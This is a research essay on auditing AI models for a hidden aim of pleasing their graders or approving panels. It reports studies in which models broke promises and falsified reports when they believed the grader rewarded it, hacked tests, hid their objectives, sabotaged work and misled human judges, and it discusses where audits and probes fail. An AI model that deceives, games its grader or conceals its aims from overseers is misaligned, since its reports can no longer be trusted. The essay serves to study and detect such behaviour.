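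$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A model that always obeys the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always obeys the rival has a gap of −100.

A simple model of the two rates shows what the gap can and can't reveal. Let the copies use the feature at some habitual rate $b$. Suppose that the grader's wish moves this rate by $g$ in whichever direction the grader wants, and the rival's wish moves it by $d$. The first copy then uses the feature at the rate $b + g - d$ and the second at $b - g + d$, so

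$$\text{grader gap} = 2(g - d).$$

The habit $b$ cancels out, which is useful because a model that just tends to write comprehensions should not look like a reward-seeker. But the score measures only the difference between the two pulls, so a model that is strongly and equally influenced by both authorities scores zero, the same as a model that ignores both.

The researchers average over features in log-odds instead of percentages because a rate that starts near 0 or 100% has little room to move, so a strong influence can look small. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 93% both multiply the odds by about 1.5, so they are about the same size in log-odds.

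### What happened as o3 trained

The team applied this to four *checkpoints* of o3, versions saved at successive points before any safety training. The checkpoints came from the same run in which Schoen and Nitishinskaya had found that metagaming increased. The team fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Each model wrote code for 14 sets of tasks. Ten of the sets also contained some moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the team scored only the style of the code.

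Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first and last checkpoints against all three rivals, with a probability that rounds to 1. The pairs without a grader moved much less. That is the important comparison, because a model that had merely become better at absorbing documents should have become more responsive to every authority. (One of these pairs, users against EU law, probably grew a little as well, with a probability of 0.98.)

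The increase was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence for it was weak on realistic programming exercises. The grader's advantage over users probably fell on tasks built around ethical dilemmas. The probabilities reflect only how many outputs the team sampled. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned model, and another fine-tune of the same checkpoint would give a somewhat different rate. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier recipe and document sets that overlapped by more than 80%, the rates stayed within six points of each other.

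Coding style involves no conflict between right and wrong, so the researchers also planted beliefs about honesty. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, the model can finish its work only with a particular editing tool, and it can get the necessary permission only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

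| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that the grader rewards completion, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled at the early checkpoint and rose by a factor of nearly 70 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

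The late copy that kept its promises may be the more revealing of the two. It was honest even though it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, apparently because it thought honesty would score well. Anyone who tested only that copy would have thought the model trustworthy. Before fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy whose grader rewarded completion. This would make sense if the checkpoint already assumed that graders care about finished work. But the comparison with the original model isn't clean. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the early checkpoint had before fine-tuning, perhaps because documents about honesty make any model think about honesty.

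This comes closer to override than the experiments with quotation marks, because one of the two actions is plainly worse. In one transcript the researchers selected, the model describes its plan as explicit deception, notes that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and goes ahead. Showing override would also require evidence that the model itself judged honesty to be better in these cases, which nobody measured.

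### Does the test find the right judge?

A large grader gap would mean little if every model showed one. The team therefore built three *model organisms*, models trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on them. They placed gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, in a simulated workspace where users, a grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted incompatible things, and instructed it to serve one of the three. They kept the runs in which it followed that instruction and rewrote its reasoning to present pleasing that authority as its own aim. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rewritten runs.

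On short Python problems, contrastive SDF identified the right authority for all three models. For the model trained to please the grader, for example, the gap between grader and users on list comprehensions was 81 points. On each of the other three sets of tasks, the method also identified the right authority for the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

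The researchers blame that model rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so training had to overcome that tendency, and it shifted the gap towards users on every set of tasks. They also consider this model the least thoroughly trained of the three, since it named users as its priority in 82% of answers to direct questions, while the other two named their own authorities in 94% and 99%. Its actions fit that explanation less well. In new cases from the simulated workspace, it did what users wanted 72% of the time, while the others served their authorities 67% and 70% of the time. The samples were small (54 cases each), but they don't suggest that its loyalty was weaker in practice.

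This failure matters for value proposals. Contrastive SDF was least reliable at recognising the model trained to please users, which is the closest of the three to a drafter that wants to please a panel. The method did detect the change that training had made, so comparing a model before and after training seems safer than relying on a single reading.

A second check used two models that the team hadn't trained. Redwood Research had taught them to *reward-hack*, in this case to pass programming tests by editing the test files. If the models had learned a broader habit of satisfying the grader, rather than a narrow trick that involves no reasoning about graders, they should show a larger gap, even on unrelated matters such as list comprehensions.

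On that feature, the average gap across the three rivals rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its reward-hacking version, and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b internalized the training more than Kimi K2.5 did. The documents didn't mention the exploits that either model had learned, so the exploits themselves probably don't explain the larger gaps.

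Even a released model can have this tendency, since the original gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points. Safety training might still have taught a finished version of o3 to put its developer first, but the team did not test one. Kimi K2.5 had almost no gap, so the tendency varies a good deal between models.

### Preferring the grader, or just remembering it?

The rival authority is supposed to make the model choose between pleasing it and pleasing the grader, but the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned the rival's wishes in their reasoning. When they mentioned anything from the planted documents, it was nearly always what the grader wanted. In one transcript, the model recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks but not that the leadership likes double ones, and it uses single ones.

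That is a different failing from knowingly siding with the grader against the developer. In the toy model, $d$ may be small because the model did not recall the rival's wish. Belief transfer could then return, since a model that does not recall what users want may assume that they want what the grader wants. The checkpoints did have the information about the rivals, since they usually answered correctly when asked directly.

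The late checkpoint mentioned the planted information more often, so the team tested whether memory could explain the increase over training. They recalculated the gaps using only outputs whose reasoning recalled at least one authority's wish correctly and got none wrong. The increase remained, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But on each of the ten tasks with a moral conflict, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs, and those few are unlikely to be typical. The filter also kept outputs that recalled only the grader's wish. How often a model thinks of its grader may itself be part of reward-seeking, so filtering out differences in recall may remove some of what the researchers wanted to measure.

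The gap could also grow because the grader's documents became more believable to o3. An automated grader that checks quotation marks is easier to imagine than company executives who care about them. If o3 learned during training that graders really are this fussy, the gap could widen without any change in whom the model tries to please. The researchers asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were lower for every authority, by less than a point, so the grader's documents didn't gain an advantage. The researchers consider this weak evidence, because a model's rating of a document it is reading may not reflect how deeply it absorbs the same document in training.

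Fine-tuning may also alter more than beliefs. The documents used in contrastive SDF described coding preferences and were not supposed to affect the models' loyalties. But after this training, the three model organisms served their chosen authorities in only 37 to 46% of workspace cases, down from around 70%, though they still favoured those authorities over the others by about three to one. The fine-tuned model that researchers test therefore differs somewhat from the original model they want to understand.

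A capable model might also realise that somebody has planted the belief. The team scanned about 80,000 outputs for signs of this and found one in which a model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. The scan would have missed any doubts that a model didn't express. Future models may be better at noticing facts that don't fit with what else they know, and developers could train them to do so, deliberately or not. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will keep working. They also had to adjust the documents and the training recipe many times to get reliable results. If they applied the method to a new model and found no gap, they couldn't tell whether the model was indifferent to graders or the planting had failed.

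### The same test for a citizens' panel

To adapt the method, researchers need a feature of a clause that is unrelated to the clause's quality. One candidate is whether the clause about later generations presents concern for them as an old custom or as a modern responsibility, since the commitment is the same either way. Researchers also need a rival to the panel, such as an advisory board that comments on drafts but has no vote.

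They would then fine-tune two copies of the drafting model. In one copy's documents, panels like traditional framing and advisory boards like modern framing, and in the other's the tastes are swapped. Both copies would get the same prompts, with the same opinions from panel members and no hint of anyone's taste in framing. Suppose that the first copy uses traditional framing in 70% of its drafts and the second in 20%. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example.) The *panel gap* is

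$$70\% - 20\% = 50 \text{ points}.$$

With 100 drafts from each copy, chance alone could move that figure by about 12 points either way.

The framing must be irrelevant to merit because a drafter ought to respond to what a panel values. If the documents had described panels that care deeply about poor households, a conscientious drafter and one that only wanted votes would both change the clause, and the experiment could not distinguish them. When the documents differ only in which framing panels like, the drafter has learned nothing about what would be good for anyone, so a change in the draft shows that the drafter is writing to win votes.

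Even this feature may not be neutral, because "traditional" might suggest to some readers that the duty is limited to one's own family, which would make it a different principle. The researchers could again compare the AI adviser's recommendations under the two versions, and ask some panel members whether they care about the framing as a matter of principle.

A panel gap of 50 points would still not establish ratifier exploitation. If the framing doesn't affect the clause's merit, choosing the one readers prefer makes the clause no worse, and a thoughtful drafter might do it out of courtesy. Testing the neutral feature measures how strongly the panel's tastes influence the draft. To find out whether the model would give up merit for approval, the researchers need a second experiment with a feature that makes the clause worse, as promise-breaking did in the coding study.

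The phrase about an unfair share could be used for this test if outside experts agree that it makes the clause vaguer without adding anything. One copy of the model would learn that panels reward reassuring phrases and advisory boards prefer plain ones, and the other would learn the reverse. Suppose the first copy includes the phrase in 65% of drafts and the second in 15%. Each copy should also rate the clause with and without the phrase when no panel is involved. If both copies rate the plain clause higher, the first is writing a clause that is worse by its own standards. If the first copy rates the reassuring version higher, it may have concluded that a phrase panels like must be a good one. That would be another case of belief transfer, this time from approval to merit, and including the phrase might be an honest mistake.

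If the developer trained the drafting model with a reward model that imitates panels, they could also use that reward model as the rival judge. Drafts that match what the reward model scores highly over what the panel prefers would show that the drafting model has learned to satisfy the reward model rather than the people it imitates.

The two copies would also be useful for testing probes. Researchers can give both the same prompt and clause, so a classifier given only the text can't tell them apart. If an approval probe scores the traditional version higher in the copy that believes panels like tradition than in the other copy, the probe must be responding to something other than the words. Researchers would need several pairs of copies, with different features, to be sure that the probe wasn't detecting an accidental trace of fine-tuning.

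Contrastive SDF also depends on the model having a clear idea of the authority. Højmark and colleagues chose graders, users and developers because any capable model has reason to represent them. A model that has seldom written for a citizens' panel may have a much vaguer idea of one. Researchers should therefore test the drafting model before and after training it on panel votes, using the same documents both times. If the panel gap rises from 10 points to 50, flaws in the documents are unlikely to explain the difference, though the model may also have become better at recalling what panels want. If the gap stays near zero, the researchers should deliberately train another copy to please panels and see whether the test can detect that.

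## Can an audit uncover a hidden aim of pleasing the judges?

Contrastive SDF requires investigators to have a specific motive in mind to test for. The team that used it on o3 already wanted to know whether the model was serving its grader, and wrote its documents to answer that question. Investigators who receive a finished drafting model may have only a few clauses that seem slightly off. They have to conduct a *hidden-objective audit*, an investigation of whether a model pursues an aim it does not disclose.

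The best-known trial of such an audit is closely relevant because the hidden aim was to please a judge. But the judge was a reward model, and many of the tricks that earned high scores from it were silly enough for anyone to notice.

### Planting the aim

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model, to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They first invented 52 *biases*, errors that reward models supposedly make. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the biases ranged from harmless preferences like that one to an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.

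The researchers made the model believe in these biases by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that had catalogued them. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 biases in its answers, leaving out the other five.

The resulting model freely admitted that it wanted a high score, so an audit would have ended quickly. The researchers therefore trained it to stop admitting this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions, which made hiding the aim another way to score well. A drafting model could learn to hide a similar aim without anyone intending it, since a panel is unlikely to approve a clause if the model explains that it used "unfair share" to win votes.

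### An aim or 47 habits?

A model that puts chocolate in omelettes may have learned only that habit, and in everyday use 47 such habits would look much like a single aim of pleasing reward models. The five biases left out of training help to tell the two apart. Chocolate in omelettes and advice about doctors are connected only by the model's belief that both affect the score, so habits learned from 47 biases shouldn't spread to the other five. The model exploited biases it had never practised exploiting, and Anthropic concludes that it did so to get a high score.

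The documents alone might have taught the model to act on all 52 biases, so researchers also have to compare the model before and after practice. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made this comparison on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model whose weights anyone can download. They used the same documents, let the model practise on 46 biases and held back five. Practice made the model exploit the held-back biases more often too.

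The behaviour spread when the team used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers. Panel votes sort naturally into pairs of accepted and rejected clauses, so a developer who trains on them may well choose DPO, the method that produced the aim. One comparison on one model is weak evidence, but it gives investigators a reason to ask how the developer used the votes in training.

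The spread has another possible explanation. When questioned before its concealment training, the Llama model described one of its quirks as common among language models and caused by biased reward models. Such a model might display every quirk on the list to match its picture of how AI systems behave, rather than to raise its score. To address this, researchers can tell the model during the test about a new reward-model error that no training document mentions, and see whether it exploits that error too. Both teams included such tests.

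### Four teams, one of them without the data

Anthropic gave its model to four teams of researchers who knew nothing about how it had been trained. The teams had different levels of access to the model. Three could also search a representative sample of its training data, while the fourth had no access to the data. After an open-ended investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To be correct, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases.

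Investigators found many quirks through conversation alone. When asked to rate its own sycophancy, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10. Some investigators used *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue. When the start looked like private notes about what not to mention, the model sometimes added a reminder not to mention reward models. They also had the model write both sides of a conversation, because it had been trained to keep secrets only in the assistant's role. When it wrote as the user, it sometimes asked pointed questions about its own behaviour.

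Three of the four teams found the model's hidden aim. All three found the small set of training documents about reward-model biases, and could then read the list of biases or ask the model to recite it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Anthropic says that data access was crucial in the game, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. A real model may also have no such documents explaining what is wrong with it.

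The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active, one of which was most active on the documents about reward-model biases. But finding these documents did not require looking inside the model. Anthropic used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and the search found them just as well because they also discussed AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

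The model's recipe for a chocolate omelette was a better test. Searching the training data for similar text returns only more recipes. But when Anthropic looked at the SAE features that were active while the model wrote the recipe, some of them concerned reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. The search could not have provided this evidence that the features influenced the recipe as well as being active.

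However, the SAE itself gave some indirect access to the training data, because the researchers had trained it on data that included the planted documents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), AI agents replayed the game, and interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that those agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data and failed with one whose training data lacked the planted documents.

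Investigators of a drafting model would have a harder start, because a reference to fairness in a clause about later generations doesn't look odd the way chocolate in an omelette does. Searching the data for text about what citizens' panels like might not reveal anything suspicious either. It would probably find reports on past panels and advice on writing clearly for the public, which an honest drafter should have read.

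### Finding the aim without the training data

The Llama replication hints that investigators might not need an SAE trained on the planted documents. Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard SAE made for the original Llama model. They added up each feature's activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and examined the 20 with the highest totals. One feature was active where the model gave a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active where the planted documents mentioned the Oxford study or described a bias.

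But in the original model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. An investigator who relied on a label from that model could easily have overlooked it. The team also knew all the biases when they picked the feature out of the 20. They ran no auditing game, and they say they don't know whether it would have led anyone to the aim.

The Llama model was harder to expose than Anthropic's. Anthropic's model revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's messages, and in 11.4% when it was asked to complete a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits. Neither method worked on the Llama model after its concealment training, and it almost never admitted what it was hiding, even when the questioner already knew.

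Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into short descriptions, have done better without access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a Claude Haiku 3.5 model with the same planted aim. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the original game. The auditor could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE only on general text.

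Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the investigator, with an NLA and no access to the training data, identified the aim in 12 to 15% of runs. Without an NLA, it succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the reply and found descriptions of the chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

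SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA helped the investigator find that connecting idea, but didn't significantly increase the number of quirks found. In an audit of a drafting model, finding the connection would mean reporting that the model writes soothing phrases and adds several unrelated touches because panels approve of them, rather than just reporting that it likes soothing phrases.

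Two details make the result less secure. The NLA worked when the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already located the relevant feature. An NLA trained two thirds of the way through often named individual biases but never mentioned reward models. Investigators who had chosen that layer would have found the biases and missed the aim. The researchers also rewrote the marking scheme from earlier experiments because they thought it gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. The change seems reasonable, and they calibrated the new scheme against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, but the new scheme favours the tool they were testing.

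An investigator that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the planted documents, did better than one that could search all the training data. The second investigator tended to assume that the fault came from later training and searched mostly there. People auditing a drafting model would be tempted to focus on the votes in the same way, but the model might have learned what panels like from ordinary writing about politics long before it was trained on any votes.

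Running the audit many times would raise the chance of success but create another problem. If each run had an independent 13% chance of finding the aim, the chance that at least one of 20 runs would find it is

$$1 - 0.87^{20} \approx 94\%.$$

On average, though, only two or three of the 20 reports would be right. In the experiment, a grader that knew the answer identified the correct reports. Real investigators would have to identify them without knowing the answer, perhaps by looking for a conclusion that several runs reached from different evidence.

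### What 56 hidden behaviours add

A single planted aim is a narrow basis for choosing tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model secretly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and another flatters every user. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. In an earlier post on the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models at first confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The stronger method, which also penalises examples of confessing, cut those rates to about 2% and 1%.

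The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It always had a chat interface, and most versions had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every set of tools. These are some of its average success rates:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
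|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

All three of the best tools are *black-box*, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. *White-box* tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with no extra tool.

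The agent was part of the problem. The researchers tested each tool alone, checking whether its output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed often failed to improve the agent's success rate, a problem the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue raw text, the agent never did. The same technique became the most successful once a helper model generated the prompts.

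Sometimes the agent had the evidence and misread it. For a model that cheats on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code, an SAE showed features related to the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Petri's summaries of another model directly described its mounting enthusiasm, which the agent mistook for sycophancy. A more capable investigator might do better, but the mistake would be easy to repeat with a drafting model because its warmth towards a panel could have several causes.

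Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time following them up. If a drafting model steered towards honesty output a confession that it had been manipulating the panel, investigators should check whether a model trained only on merit produces the same confession when steered the same way.

One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles ratifier exploitation. Models with this behaviour give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the helper model's prompts led the target to write user messages, it wrote them as people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated different people, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models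 with the weaker training against confession. A drafting model could similarly write what it expects voting panel members to say, which might show investigators which kinds of panel change its behaviour.

AuditBench set its agent a different problem from Anthropic's game, so its results are less discouraging for interpretability than they look. The AuditBench agent only has to say what a model does, and black-box tools suit that task because they produce more behaviour to look at. In Anthropic's game the investigator has to explain why the model does it, and there the NLA made the difference. An audit of a drafting model has to answer both questions. Outsiders may be able to establish, without looking inside the model, that it writes soothing phrases for voting panels. Showing that it does so to win votes, and against its own assessment, probably also requires internal evidence.

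The success rates are weak evidence of how often an audit of a drafting model would succeed. On the hardest AuditBench models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) also found that the way researchers plant a flaw affects how well interpretability tools recover it. A drafting model shaped by votes would have learned from examples rather than from documents describing its behaviour, which makes it closer to the hardest AuditBench models.

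### Auditing a drafting model

Suppose a developer asks investigators whether its drafting model has come to write for votes. The following audit is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. The investigators would need:

- the model's weights, and a copy of the model from before it trained on any votes
- the training data and, if the developer used one, the reward model that imitated panels
- the ratification records, including what panel members wrote, which clauses they saw, how they voted and which drafts never reached them
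- outside experts to judge a sample of past clauses
- permission to run new drafts past panels that don't have a vote.

The unused drafts are easy to forget, but without them the investigators could blame the model for what selection among its drafts did.

The records are the best place to start because they can provide a list of things that please the judge, like the one Anthropic's teams found in the planted documents. The investigators would look for features of wording that raised approval but that the experts consider empty. If they test 200 features and accept any result that chance would produce one time in 20, about ten will pass by luck, so they should search half of the votes and confirm the findings on the other half. Suppose twelve features are confirmed, including vague mentions of fairness, a brief reference to tradition and a closing sentence that thanks the panel for its guidance.

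They would then compare how often the current model and the earlier copy use each feature when writing for the same panels. An increase would show that training on votes changed the drafts, but twelve separate habits could explain it as easily as a single aim. A developer can test which is true by borrowing the idea of the five held-out biases. Before training, it would choose a few of the features, such as the closing thanks, and remove every clause that contains them from the training votes. If the trained model still starts using those features, it has learned something more general than the phrases that won votes.

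This test is weaker for drafting than it was for chocolate and doctors. Features that please people tend to occur together in ordinary writing, so a model that has learned a polite style might thank the panel without aiming to win votes. The held-back features should therefore be as unlike the others as possible. One could be a preference for clauses with an even number of words, if the records contain such a preference. Even then, the earlier copy of the model must know about the preference somehow, because a model can't pursue a preference it doesn't know about.

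Once the investigators have a list of suspicious behaviours to explain, they can use white-box tools. They could run NLAs from several layers over clauses that contain different features and look for one explanation that recurs across all of them, such as "panels approve of this". If the thanks, the tradition and the vague fairness all disappear when the investigators suppress the corresponding direction, but not when they suppress random directions, the features probably share a cause.

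Finding that cause wouldn't be enough to show that the model aims to please the judges. In the NLA experiment, an investigator won by showing that the target knew its quirks were reward-model biases. But an honest drafter may also know that panels like a phrase, and may use it because it thinks the phrase is good, so the investigators still need evidence of override. They should also repeat the comparison between voting and non-voting panels with the model writing some of the panel members' messages, since having the model write other speakers' messages worked best on the AuditBench model that treated Anthropic's staff differently.

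A second team with access to the model but not the ratification records would be useful. If it reaches the same conclusion from activations and conversation alone, the developer has some reason to trust those methods on models with poor ratification records. If only the team with the records succeeds, the developer learns that success depended mostly on the records, as it depended on the data in Anthropic's game.

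### When can the investigators stop?

Anthropic's teams could submit an answer and find out whether they were right. Nobody can check investigators' answers about a real drafting model, so they need another way to test their methods. One way is to hide the model among others whose aims somebody else knows.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit on five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two left benign. A researcher had two hours to review about 2,100 automated test conversations and give a probability that each model was a saboteur. He put all three saboteurs above 97% and both benign models below 50%. The saboteurs didn't try to hide, so the result doesn't show that he would catch a model trained to conceal its aim. Including the benign models was still useful because they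 also behaved oddly, and without them he might have taken any oddity for sabotage.

For the drafting model, a separate team would prepare some copies with a planted aim of pleasing panels and others trained on expert judgements of merit. The investigators would audit all of them, along with the real model, without knowing which was which. The copies give two numbers: the share $p$ of planted aims that the audit catches, and the share $q$ of clean models that it wrongly accuses. If the investigators thought beforehand that the real model had the aim with probability $\pi$, and they find nothing, the probability becomes

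$$\frac{\pi(1-p)}{\pi(1-p) + (1-\pi)(1-q)}.$$

If $\pi = 30\%$ and an audit that catches 80% of planted aims and wrongly flags 10% of clean models finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim falls to about 9%. If the audit catches only 15%, roughly how often a single NLA run succeeded, and wrongly flags 3%, the probability falls only to 27%. The weaker audit is worth running for the leads it may produce, but finding nothing is little reason to stop looking.

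A few copies aren't enough to estimate $p$ well. An audit that catches 74% of planted aims on average would still catch ten out of ten about one time in 20. The estimate also applies to the real model only if any hidden aim it has is about as hard to find as the planted ones.

When the investigators do find an aim, they have to decide whether they have found all the ways in which it affects the drafts. The overlap between two teams working separately gives a rough estimate. If one team finds $n_1$ features that the model uses to win votes, the other finds $n_2$, and $k$ appear on both lists, the total is about

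$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{k}.$$

Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 features, with six in common. Together they have found 16 different features out of an estimated 20, so they should keep looking. If they had nine in common, they would have found 13 out of an estimated 13.3 and could reasonably stop. The formula assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. But both teams will take some phrases for good writing, and those will be missing from both lists and from the estimate.

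The investigators should fix their time limit and the probability at which they would block the model before they begin. They should also have people read the most suspicious individual drafts. In the sabotage exercise, the automated auditor's overall reports and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but that evidence was lost when the program summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A drafting model that seeks votes only on the rare questions where panels err would similarly leave a few telling clauses among thousands of sound ones.

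## How far can an internal reading be trusted?

An audit's success at finding planted aims is a guide to its success on a real drafting model only if aims learned from votes leave the same kind of trace. An experiment with human judges gives some reason to doubt that they do.

### A flaw that nobody planted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method, and measured how well people could judge the models' work before and after this training. Some models answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for their choice. Another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. Both groups earned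 more for judging correctly.

The researchers did not intend any of the rewards to encourage deception. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because judges in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

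After training, people accepted wrong work much more often:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness barely improved. The judges put no less effort into checking the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the problem seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

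The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed the judge's first test and the original model's program failed it, although the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original's passed 58.3%.

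Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the faulty work from the model's internals. Earlier researchers had built a probe to detect a *sleeper agent*, a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears in its prompt. They derived the probe from a single pair of examples, one in which an AI says it is helpful and one in which it says it isn't, and its AUROC on the sleeper agent was 99.3%. On the model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training, the same approach did little better than guessing. This was the best result from a search over many settings, and Wen and colleagues had replaced the original direction with a small neural network, which should have favored the method.

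They conclude that success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. Another explanation is that the model didn't know its programs were wrong. A small model could learn that a certain kind of tangled code scores well without being able to recognize the bugs in it, and then there would be no bad intention for a probe to detect. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. For a drafting model, the first would correspond to writing the soothing clause against its own assessment, and the second to sincerely rating that clause higher.

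Later work on behaviour that researchers did not plant is more encouraging. Nobody deliberately trained Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English prompts in Russian, but researchers used the NLA descriptions to identify a possible cause, which the training data confirmed. Grader awareness in Mythos 5 also arose in ordinary training, and suppressing it changed how the model presented its work. But those studies looked for a representation of the reader or the grader, while the failed probe had to detect that the work was bad. Together, these results suggest that researchers will find ratifier modelling more easily than override.

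The judges' error rates shouldn't be applied to a citizens' panel. A panel can take longer than three minutes and discuss what it reads, and a 28-word clause has little room for invented statistics. But the judges had the source passage and a right answer to look for, while a panel deciding what an AI adviser owes to people not yet born has no passage to check and no right answer to find.

### Who can label a draft as exploitative?

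To measure a probe's accuracy, researchers need drafts they already know to be exploitative and drafts they know to be sound. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a shortage of such examples is the main obstacle to detecting deception. They focus on *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Calling behaviour strategic therefore requires a claim about what the system believes and wants, which researchers cannot check directly.

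They borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to conclude. The dog and the poker player can look alike from outside, and changing the victim's state of mind is how to tell them apart. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, it is probably following a habit.

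The same test works for the phrase about an unfair share. Researchers could add to the panel's opinions a line in which several members say they distrust vague promises about fairness. A model that includes the phrase because of its expected effect on the panel should drop it or make it more precise. If the phrase stays, the model has probably learned that clauses about money contain such phrases. That habit isn't strictly ratifier exploitation, because it doesn't use a representation of the ratifiers, but the panel still gets the same empty phrase.

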